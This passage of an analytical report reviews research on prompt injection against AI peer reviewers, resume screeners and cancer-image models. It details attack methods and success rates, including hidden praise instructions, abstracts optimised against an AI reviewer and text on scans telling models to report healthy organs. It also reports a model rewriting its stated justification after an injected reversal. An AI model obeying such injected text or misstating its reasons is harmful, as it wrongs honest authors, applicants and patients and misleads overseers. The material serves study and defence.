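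Each model scored papers from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, such as novelty and technical soundness. The total, out of 35, determined which of seven decisions a paper received. The largest average gain Sahoo and colleagues report is 13.95 points, for Mistral Small, an open model, when it received deliberately misspelled text. The table applies a 14-point gain to each decision.

| Original decision | Original score | Score after a gain of 14 | New decision |
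|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 0–5 | 14–19 | weak reject or borderline |
| Reject | 6–10 | 20–24 | borderline or weak accept |
| Weak reject | 11–15 | 25–29 | weak accept or accept |
| Borderline | 16–20 | 30–34 | accept or strong accept |
| Weak accept | 21–25 | 35 | strong accept |

A paper with 12 points, a weak reject, would rise to 26, an accept, if it gained the average amount. A paper with 11 points would reach only 25, a weak accept. Not all papers will gain the average amount, since one with 30 points can gain at most 5.

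The share of papers that each model accepted gives a better idea of how many decisions changed.

| Model | Documents | Largest rise in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | 200 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 81.6 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 200 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 200 | 47.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 200 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 200 | 37.5 |
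| Tulu 3 8B | 200 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.0 |

The top figure is a net change in acceptances, though Sahoo and colleagues call it a "flip rate". The acceptance rate could rise by 86 points only if Mistral Small had accepted at most 14% of the documents beforehand. ICLR had accepted 22.5% of them, so some of the new acceptances matched the conference's decisions and arguably corrected a mistake, but well over 100 of the others must have been wrong.

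Average scores can hide flipped decisions. Sahoo and colleagues describe Qwen 3 as remarkably resilient because its average scores mostly changed by less than 2.3 points, yet one attack raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average gain of 2.54 points came with a 13-percentage-point rise in the acceptance rate, or about six more papers. Many of these papers were presumably close to the decision boundary. Tulu 3 seems to have reacted to the presence of extra text rather than its content, because its score rose by about 7.2 points for many different kinds of hidden text.

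None of the 15 attacks changed GPT-5's acceptance rate, and the changes in its average score that Sahoo and colleagues mention range from −0.96 to +0.34 points. This is encouraging, but a sample of 50 documents could easily miss an attack that works a few percent of the time. The test also used fixed hidden texts, and attacks on Jev usually worked much better when the attacker could revise the text. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be more or less resistant.

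Appeals to authority sometimes backfired. A hidden claim that other researchers unanimously supported the paper lowered Falcon 3's average score by 4.07 points and its acceptance rate by 19.6 percentage points. The same claim lowered GPT-5's score by almost a point. Sahoo and colleagues think the models treated such claims as irrelevant or incoherent, though they didn't test this. The effect also varied with the claim and the model. An invented endorsement by an expert lowered Gemma 3's score by 3.95 points but raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 54.8 percentage points. An author who didn't know which model the reviewer used would therefore risk a lower score.

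The reviewer's prompt to the model also matters. In Lin's informal test, hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism, but Lin also cites an earlier experiment in which hidden instructions raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. Careful design doesn't seem to solve the problem. The review system in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reads a paper in several passes and is good at finding contradictions planted in the text, but it was still vulnerable to manipulation.

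### Rewording the abstract

Someone may find the text a cheating author hides in a paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, instead made visible changes to the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of the text of a typical conference paper. They left the experiments and conclusions the same.

The experiment used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half generated by AI. For each attack, a language model wrote new abstracts, usually about 20, and a program kept the one that an AI reviewer rated highest. The attack had three versions. The first kept the abstract's exact meaning, the second wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third overstated the paper's contribution. The reviewers, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, scored each paper on ICLR's ten-point scale.

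The attack succeeded about 38% of the time. When it did, the average score rose by 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini and by 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on papers that the AI reviewer had initially rejected.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the edited one. They counted a success if the average score rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 38% is for the best of the three versions, so each paper had three chances to pass the test, and chance alone could produce successes on up to 15% of papers rather than 5%. The 38% is still well above that, but the effect is smaller than it first looks.

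They also report that the average score rose by any amount for more than 60% of papers. This is much weaker evidence. If the original abstract and the three new ones were equally good, the original would get the highest average only about one time in four, so we'd expect an apparent improvement on up to 75% of papers.

A successful attack also didn't necessarily change the AI reviewer's recommendation. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance line and 6 is just above it. Papers in the "reject" group started below 4 and gained about 1.25 points or a little more when the attack worked. A paper that went from 3.5 to 4.75 would count as a success, but the AI reviewer would still recommend rejecting it. Some individual reviews jumped from 3 to 6. Borderline papers, with scores from 4 to 7, needed a smaller gain, but the attack succeeded on fewer than 30% of them and added only about 0.75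 points. The share of papers that crossed the acceptance line was therefore probably well below 38%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues think the results for rejected papers show that AI reviewers are especially unstable when they rate a paper poorly. That may be right, but low scores also have more room to rise. And a paper that scored low by chance in its first eight reviews will tend to do better in the next eight, even if its abstract stays the same.

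Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, using only the version that writes a new abstract. It did less well there, succeeding on four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT 5.4 Mini. One success in 20 is what a 5% test would produce by chance, on average. These papers were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of the model's input.

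The ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation, even though a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The new abstracts written from a summary were slightly less predictable to an older language model. This suggests that smoother prose wasn't the cause, although predictability is a crude measure of good writing.

Writing a new abstract from a summary was also the most effective version, ahead of overstating the contribution. Its instructions required the abstract to stay faithful to the paper and avoid hype. An honest author who asks a chatbot to improve an abstract does much the same thing, except that the attacker tests many drafts on an AI reviewer and keeps the one that scores best. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that human experts would rate the paper the same with either abstract. But if a new abstract explained the paper better, a somewhat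 higher score might be fair.

For a typical conference paper, the attack took about five minutes and cost $1. Some of the new abstracts also raised scores from other models and under other review instructions, although less often, so the author doesn't need to know which model a reviewer uses. Spending more probably helps. On one paper that had resisted the standard attack, spending about 17 times as much raised the score by roughly another point.

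*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) similarly found that revising only a paper's presentation raised AI reviewers' scores by far more than the scores varied between repeated reviews of the same text.

### How steady are AI reviewers without an attack?

That comparison matters because AI reviewers often give the same paper different scores when they review it again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues, published on 14 October 2026. They had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

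GPT-6 Sol gave 43.5% of papers more than one score across ten runs, but a single odd score is enough to put a paper in that group, so any two runs disagree less often. If each of those papers received just two different scores, two randomly chosen runs would disagree on between 9% and 24% of all papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, though a one-point difference can still turn a 5 into a 6.

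Other studies found somewhat steadier reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the most consistent were Jev and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they gave only a rating on a six-level scale, their rating changed on a second run in 5% to 6% of cases.

An author normally gets one AI review, not the average of eight, so it is fairer to compare an attack's effect with the noise in a single review. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured this noise by having models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores for the same paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 1.24, two reviews of an unchanged paper would typically differ by more than the 1.31 points that a successful new abstract gained from Gemini 3 Flash, a related model. At 0.5, they would typically differ by less than the 0.88 points gained from GPT 5.4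 Mini. But unlike an attack, which helps only the author who uses it, noise helps roughly as many authors as it hurts.

The choice of model can also affect the rating. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked several models to place about two dozen ICLR papers among all submissions. The median paper ranked at the 55th percentile with Claude Opus 4.6 and at the 45th with Opus 5.5. Changing the amount of reasoning had a smaller effect, and Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers the same rating at two reasoning settings.

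Many models are also too generous. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from a GPT model and 7.9 from Llama and Qwen models. A conference that applied its usual acceptance threshold to these scores would accept far too many papers, even without an attack. It would probably accept the highest-scoring papers instead, and then a modest gain could matter a lot. The GPT model's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.0 across papers. If they followed a bell curve, an extra 0.88 points would move an average paper ahead of about 80% of the others.

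### Does an inflated review change an editor's mind?

In the official systems, a person usually makes the final decision, so an attack on the AI reviewer succeeds only if it also sways the editor. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that inflated AI reviews could shift some editorial recommendations from rejection to acceptance. This is plausible, but none of their experiments involved human editors.

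One reason to expect an effect is that the new abstracts often made the eight AI reviews of a paper agree more closely, and an editor might trust reviews more when they agree. But an editor who sees only one AI review wouldn't notice the difference. AAAI's AI reviews gave no scores, so a cheating author there would have to rely on warmer wording.

In the closest experiment, reported in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had nine models act as editors and decide on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, based on their reviews. All nine models disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 5.8% of papers when the reviews were written by humans, and on 11.2% when they were written by AI. So the source of the reviews affects the decision when the editor is a model. Human editors may be more sceptical of an AI review, or too busy to check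 it.

The evidence on human decisions is mixed, and none of it involves attacks. In the ICML experiment, the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But the experiment compared two policies, not reviews with and without AI, and many reviewers under the ban used a model anyway, so the two groups may not have behaved very differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues also cite *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), in which Russo and others found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. If that's correct, what a model writes does affect human decisions, and an inflated review could have some influence. To find out how much, someone would have to show editors the reviews from before and after an attack.

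### Hidden prompts in real papers

Some authors have already tried to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication. Lin searched for more and found 18 such manuscripts in total. Ten contained a simple demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three listed strengths for the review to praise and harmless weaknesses it could mention. All 18 contain instruction injections, meaning text that tells the model what to do or answer.

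Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from each other. Lin found none on four other preprint sites and none in published papers. But 18 is a minimum, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

One author planned to withdraw their manuscript. Another defended the instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doesn't find this convincing, because a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would trap them just as well, yet every instruction Lin found would have helped the author. That is a good argument that the trap isn't the full explanation, although some authors may have wanted both to punish lazy reviewers and to benefit from them. Lin calls inserting these instructions a "questionable research practice", a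 milder category than misconduct, partly because the motives probably varied.

Hidden prompts had appeared in published papers by November 2026. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes one in an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors had confirmed inserting the instructions. Retraction Watch also describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published papers, found a hidden instruction inside a figure. The journal version doesn't contain it.

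None of these prompts is publicly known to have changed a review decision. The retracted article passed peer review, but its reviewers may not have used a model, and they might have recommended it anyway. The prompt clearly influenced only the later decision to retract. To show that it also affected the article's acceptance, an investigator would need to know that a reviewer gave the file to a model, what the model would have written without the prompt, and whether the editor relied on that review. Journals rarely have this information.

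### What the rules forbid

The big machine-learning conferences now treat hidden prompts as cheating. Li, Zhang and colleagues summarise the rules for 2026.

| Conference | Hidden prompts in papers | Reviewers' use of language models |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2026 | Collusion and an ethics violation, which can lead to rejection without review | Forbidden for writing reviews |
| ICLR 2026 | Collusion, for which both author and reviewer may be accountable | Allowed if the reviewer discloses it |
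| ICML 2026 | Rejection without review, which can extend to the author's other papers and to co-authors' papers | Forbidden or limited, depending on the policy assigned |

ICLR's rule is unusual because it also holds the reviewer responsible. This seems fair, because the hidden text has no effect unless someone gives the paper to a model and passes on the result. ICML's penalty is the harshest, since an author's colleagues could also lose their papers over one hidden sentence. Outside the conferences, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September that guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts.

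Journals differ more on what reviewers may do. According to Lin, in July 2025 Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. An earlier survey of 100 leading medical journals found that 46% banned it, 32% allowed some use and 22% gave no guidance.

Journals can at least enforce a ban on hidden prompts. Lin suggests that they compare the text stored in a submitted file with the text visible on the page, which should expose most hidden instructions before a reviewer opens the paper. This check would not catch a reworded abstract, and journals could hardly forbid authors to revise their abstracts.

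## Can applicants sway an AI resume screener?

Job applicants, like paper authors, write nearly everything the screener reads. A program often reads their resume first. Employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that they score and rank resumes automatically before any direct human contact, mainly for graduate jobs and jobs that attract many applicants (*Key findings: how are employers automating their recruitment processes*).

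A recruiting-software company let researchers search its files, so the count of hidden prompts from job applicants is much larger than the only count from authors, which is a handful of manuscripts.

### Hidden text in real resumes

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden text in the PDF files of 196,682 resumes from the company hireEZ. A product that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 of the resumes, dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers store applications, and went back to July 2019.

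Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text in resumes. The cheaper one measures how visible each piece of text is, for example from its size and its contrast with the background. A language model then classifies any nearly invisible text as an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The other detector turns each page into an image and gives a model both the images and the extracted text, and the model lists anything that appears only in the text. This takes about 25 seconds per resume, compared with 1.35 for the cheaper detector, and costs 134 times as much. The researchers therefore used the cheaper one for their count, and it flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%.

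Some of these were false alarms. To find out how many, they ran both detectors on 62,029 of the newer resumes and checked samples by hand.

| Which detector flagged the resume | Resumes | Checked by hand | Real attempts among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cheaper one | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based one | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

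The cheaper detector flagged 793 of these resumes (517 + 276). If the samples are representative, all of the 517 and 60% of the 276 were real attempts, or about 683 in total, which gives a precision of 86.1%. At the same precision, the 2,030 flagged resumes in the whole collection would include about 1,750 real attempts, or 0.9% of all resumes. This assumes that the detector was as precise on the older resumes, which the hand check didn't cover.

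Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some attempts, but that doesn't quite follow, since false alarms inflate the count. The part they checked had about 110 false alarms and only 41 known misses, though there could be many unknown misses. They found no hidden text in 100 resumes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, there would be another 1,800 attempts among the 61,151 resumes that neither detector flagged. The share of these newer resumes with hidden text could therefore be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4%.

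The trend is also less clear than the study's abstract suggests. In the older collection, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes from late 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%. The abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. That is true of the estimated number of such resumes in the matching product, because more people were applying, but not of their share. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that applicants heard about prompt injection in 2024 and later became more worried about getting caught, which is plausible, but they have no direct evidence for it.

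### Keywords rather than commands

Applicants were hiding text in their resumes in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. The hidden text was mostly keywords then and still is. A language model classified 95.7% of the hidden texts in the older collection and 90.5% in the newer one as data injections, meaning they contained no instructions. Lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants copied requirements from the job advert, or added work experience or certificates.

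That leaves roughly 140 resumes with instruction injections, or about one in 1,400. Hidden text in academic papers seems to consist mostly of instructions instead, since all 18 manuscripts that Lin found contained them. The difference makes sense if applicants are mainly trying to fool keyword searches, which peer review doesn't use. The hidden instructions were ordinary readable sentences, and none looked like the product of an automated search. About 60% of them combined several well-known tricks.

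Detectors that look for commands do badly on material like this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried three general-purpose ones on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but its low precision implies that it flagged about 9,700 of the 10,000 resumes. The test favored the researchers' own two detectors, because the team had chosen the 100 from resumes that both of those had flagged. Still, a list of programming tools is normal content for a resume, so a program that reads only the text has little evidence of an attack.

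This study doesn't show that anyone gained from hidden text. The resumes came without hiring decisions, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues deliberately avoided trying the texts on working screening systems. We don't know how many of the applicants were lying. Some may have had every skill they listed in hidden text and just wanted to make sure the software detected them.

### What hidden text does to a model's rating

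In experiments, hidden text can sway an AI resume screener, at least when the model reads all of it. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used 150 pairs, each with a real job advert and a real LinkedIn profile. Nine models, three of them in two reasoning modes, rated each candidate as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if it raised the rating by at least one level.

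The hidden text was one of four kinds: an instruction to rate the candidate highly, a list of keywords from the job advert, a made-up previous job, or a notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The table gives the success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
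| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |

Keywords, the method real applicants favour most, were usually the least effective, and the notice about relaxed requirements was usually the most effective. But the notice was much longer than the plain instruction and, like it, contained an instruction to rate applicants as strong matches. So it isn't clear how much of the notice's success came from the claim about the requirements.

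With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini (the top two rows) raised their ratings for nearly every candidate, whatever the hidden text contained. Mu and colleagues suggest that this happened because OpenAI's safety training teaches models to avoid harmful outputs, and a generous rating isn't harmful. Or the models may have reacted to the presence of extra text, as one of the AI reviewers in the peer-review experiments seemed to. A neutral hidden text would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but all four kinds tested favoured the candidate. More reasoning cut GPT-5 Mini's average from about 95% to about 20%.

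The position of the text mattered less than its content. In Mu and colleagues' results, profile fields such as the name or location worked best in six of the twelve set-ups and the end of the resume in four, although they describe the end as the most effective place in their discussion section.

Three annotators with hiring experience rated 61 of the pairs. All three agreed on only 20, and they rejected 19 of those. Without hidden text, the models also rejected 94.7% of these 19 pairs. With hidden text, they rated 42.2% as potential or strong matches, averaged over all the models, texts and positions. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but these higher ratings are hard to defend as reasonable differences of opinion.

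### One cheat or many?

Applicants compete, so what one gains depends on what the others do. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In each pool, one or more resumes contained an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. Neither sentence mentioned a new qualification.

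In the first experiment, all ten candidates had the same experience and only one resume had the extra sentence. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by an average of 4.2 places when the sentence was praise and 4.1 when it was an instruction. The average place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so the candidate typically finished first or close to it. GPT-4o Mini was harder to sway, moving the candidate up in 7% of cases with praise and 60% with an instruction.

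In the second experiment, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. Baxi and colleagues conclude that the attack can occasionally put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. This seems too mild for DeepSeek, where the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places. Even if DeepSeek had otherwise put all five of these candidates in the bottom five places, their average place would have been eighth. The candidate who used the instruction must therefore have finished at 1.5 or better on average, which usually means ahead of everyone with twice the experience. With GPT-4o Mini, the average gain was 2.6 places.

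The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the same trick, because they can't all move up the ranking. With DeepSeek, the advantage had almost disappeared once eight of the ten resumes contained the sentence. But real applicants seem to be far from that point. If 1% of them hide text, someone who does so in a pool of ten will be the only one 91% of the time (0.99⁹).

Baxi and colleagues measured where applicants ranked, not whether they were selected. If an employer interviews all ten candidates, moving from sixth to second doesn't affect whether an applicant gets an interview. If it interviews only the top three, the applicant gains an interview and the candidate who had been third loses one.

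### Requests from applicants and from recruiters

People inside the company may also want to sway the screener. A recruiter might ask it to shortlist someone who lacks a required qualification. Many companies let a senior manager make that exception, so the same request can be legitimate from a manager but manipulative from a recruiter. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that a change of decision is legitimate only if someone with the right authority caused it.

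*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether models follow authorised requests to change a hiring requirement and refuse unauthorised ones. The study used four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) and 56 resumes for 14 jobs. Given only the hiring rule, the models complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate. Adding a rule about who may change what reduced this to 6%. When the software also marked the user's text throughout to show the model where it came from, the rate fell to about 1%. With both measures in place, three of the four models still complied with every authorised request.

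Roy and colleagues then put the request in the resume. The added text claimed that a manager had already chosen the applicant, that somebody had approved an exception, or that loosely related experience was good enough at this stage. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. Roy and colleagues report that protection cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but this can't be true of every model, because Nemotron kept complying even when the software had marked the whole resume as the applicant's text. GPT-OSS resisted completely after a simple warning that the resume was evidence and not a source of instructions. Roy and colleagues also used fixed texts and didn't revise them after each failure.

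Warnings can hurt honest applicants too. When Mu and colleagues added a rule to reject anyone trying to cheat, the share of unaltered profiles that passed fell from 46.2% to 33.7%.

A recruiter may not catch a manipulated decision by reading the model's reasons. Roy and colleagues compared the reasons before and after an attack in 2,191 cases. The attack reversed the decision in 93 cases, and in all 93 the stated justification had a new fault. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to match. A recruiter who trusted that explanation would think the applicant had the missing qualification.

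### Are recruiters right that hidden prompts don't work?

Some recruiters think hidden prompts don't work, according to the headline of a 2025 article by Jeff Rumage on the technology jobs site Built In (cited by Baxi and colleagues). Whether they're right depends largely on what happens to a resume before a language model reads it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that screening systems typically split a resume into fields, such as skills, experience and education. They often then compare these with the job's requirements by matching keywords or applying simple rules. The software may well discard a sentence that tells the model to hire someone, because it doesn't belong in any field, but a hidden list of skills would go straight into the skills field. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis about why applicants prefer keywords. If it's correct, recruiters could be right about hidden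 commands but wrong about hidden text in general.

The experiments don't settle the matter because all three teams skipped this step and gave the model the text of the profile or resume directly. This may also explain why keywords did so poorly for Mu and colleagues. A keyword search counts a word wherever it appears, but a language model that reads the full text can detect that none of the applicant's jobs involved the skill.

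Splitting a resume into fields doesn't guarantee safety either. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, hidden text often worked best inside fields that a screening system would normally keep, such as the name or location. An employer that replaces its keyword search with a model that reads the full text makes its screening more like the experiments.

Recruiters' experience is weak evidence of whether applicants can sway a screener, because recruiters mostly notice the attempts that fail. An employer could find out more by testing its own system on resumes with and without hidden text. It would need to submit each resume several times, since some systems give the same resume different scores.

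### The same CV, different scores

In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Two staff members, one applying as a legal officer and the other as a technologist, each sent the same CV to ten identical job listings (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July, reports that Talenteria gave identical legal officer CVs scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. In a second round, Privacy International told the platform to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal officer applications scored below 6, while others met the threshold. The platform did not apply the rule consistently. It left both low-scoring applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7, and it rejected only two of the technologist applications, although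 all of them scored below 6.

Talenteria (2026) acknowledged in its reply that scores can vary and that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. The company has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, so its current scores may be steadier. Manatal was more consistent on some tests, giving eight of the ten technologist CVs the same 28% match. But when Privacy International added a language requirement to the legal officer job, the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV mentioned no language skills.

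Variation like this makes it hard for applicants to learn what works. Someone who added hidden text to the legal officer CV and saw the score go from 5.5 to 7.2 would naturally assume the text raised it, even if it had no effect.

Other defects are more systematic. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two resumes at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Results also depended on whether the model gave a score or a shortlisting decision. After Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each resume, Nemotron's average score fell for all 14 jobs, but it shortlisted a smaller share of resumes for only two.

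The employer's choice of model can matter more than anything the applicant does. Mu and colleagues compared three models on 463 job-candidate pairs, without any attack, and all three gave the same rating for only 20.7% of the pairs. A small DeepSeek model rated 80.3% of the candidates as at least potential matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 19.9%.

### Do screeners prefer AI-written resumes?

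Privacy International also applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written, and both platforms scored them higher than the staff members' own, despite obvious faults such as a placeholder where the technologist's degree should have been. The test can't show that the platforms prefer AI-written text, because the staff had given ChatGPT the entire job advert, whereas their own CVs only listed education and work experience. The ChatGPT versions therefore probably shared many more words with the advert. Privacy International itself suggests keyword matching as an explanation, in which case the visible text would have worked in the same way as a hidden list of keywords.

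*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a better-controlled test using 2,245 resumes that people wrote before language models were in wide use. Each of nine models wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the resume, then chose between its own version and the original. When choosing, the models saw only the two summaries, with no job description, so the task was simpler than real screening.

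The larger models still favoured their own versions by 67 to 82 percentage points after Xu, Li and Jiang adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary and tone. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which is equivalent to choosing its own version about 91% of the time. Statistical adjustments can't fully capture good writing, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own version even when the people thought the original was better.

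Xu, Li and Jiang call this self-preference, but part of it may be a general preference for text written by language models. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama showed almost no preference between its own and GPT-4o's. If the preference is partly general, an applicant would benefit from using a chatbot even without knowing which model the employer uses. The preference was weaker but still present when the models only polished the original summary, which is probably closer to what most applicants ask for.

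Xu, Li and Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates' resumes, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the model, and the same model picked four of the ten for interview. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

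These were models of GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may behave differently. Telling Llama to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its preference from 79 to 30 points, but the same instruction reduced GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61.

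## What is known about medicine, finance and the courts?

Hospitals, lenders and courts also have to sort cases, often by how urgent or risky they are. A model that does this can wrongly clear a case or wrongly flag one, and the two errors usually harm different people.

| Decision | Who pays if the model wrongly clears the case | Who pays if it wrongly flags the case |
|---|---|---|
| Does this scan show cancer? | The patient, whose treatment starts late | The patient, who goes through needless tests |
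| Is this emergency patient urgent? | The patient, who waits too long | Other patients, who wait longer |
| Is this loan or claim high risk? | The lender or insurer | An honest applicant or claimant |
| Is this court filing defective? | The opposing party | The person who filed it |

The best evidence of deliberate attacks in these fields comes from experiments on medical images, and even those are small. There is little public evidence of such attacks in finance or the courts.

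### Cancer images

Some language models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can target them by writing on an image. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included liver scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and tissue samples, and the tumours were easy to see.

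The attack was an instruction to report a healthy organ. It appeared in the prompt, on the image, or on another image that the model received first. On some images, the text was tiny or almost the same colour as the background. The researchers ran each version three times, and a doctor judged whether the answers missed the tumour.

| Model | Tumours missed without the attack | Tumours missed with the attack | Rise as a share of tumours found without the attack |
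|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the rise in the share of missed tumours, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o. The usual measure is the share of correct answers that the attack turns wrong. For GPT-4o this was about 86% (67/78), because the model found only 78% of the tumours without the attack. The last column gives this measure for all four models, but the values are approximate because the attacked and unattacked rates come from different numbers of answers.

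GPT-4o and Reka Core missed tumours about as often when the text was hard to see as when it was easy to see. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of tumours with faint text, compared with 35% with no attack, but this difference is probably due to chance in a small sample.

Every image in the study showed cancer, so the researchers could measure missed tumours but not false alarms. A model that reported a tumour in every image would have got a perfect score. The models date from 2024, and the researchers measured what the models wrote, not what a doctor would have done after reading it.

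Patients rarely have a reason to hide their own tumours, so the likely attackers differ from those in other fields, such as claimants and job applicants. Clusmann and colleagues consider criminals, malicious insiders and hostile states, who might alter an image before it reaches the hospital or on its way to the company that runs the model. Someone with that much access could do a lot of harm without a language model, for example by swapping two patients' scans, but text added to an image may be harder to trace.

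The researchers also tried some simple countermeasures. Reminding the model to behave ethically cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't help those three either.

### Bleeding during surgery

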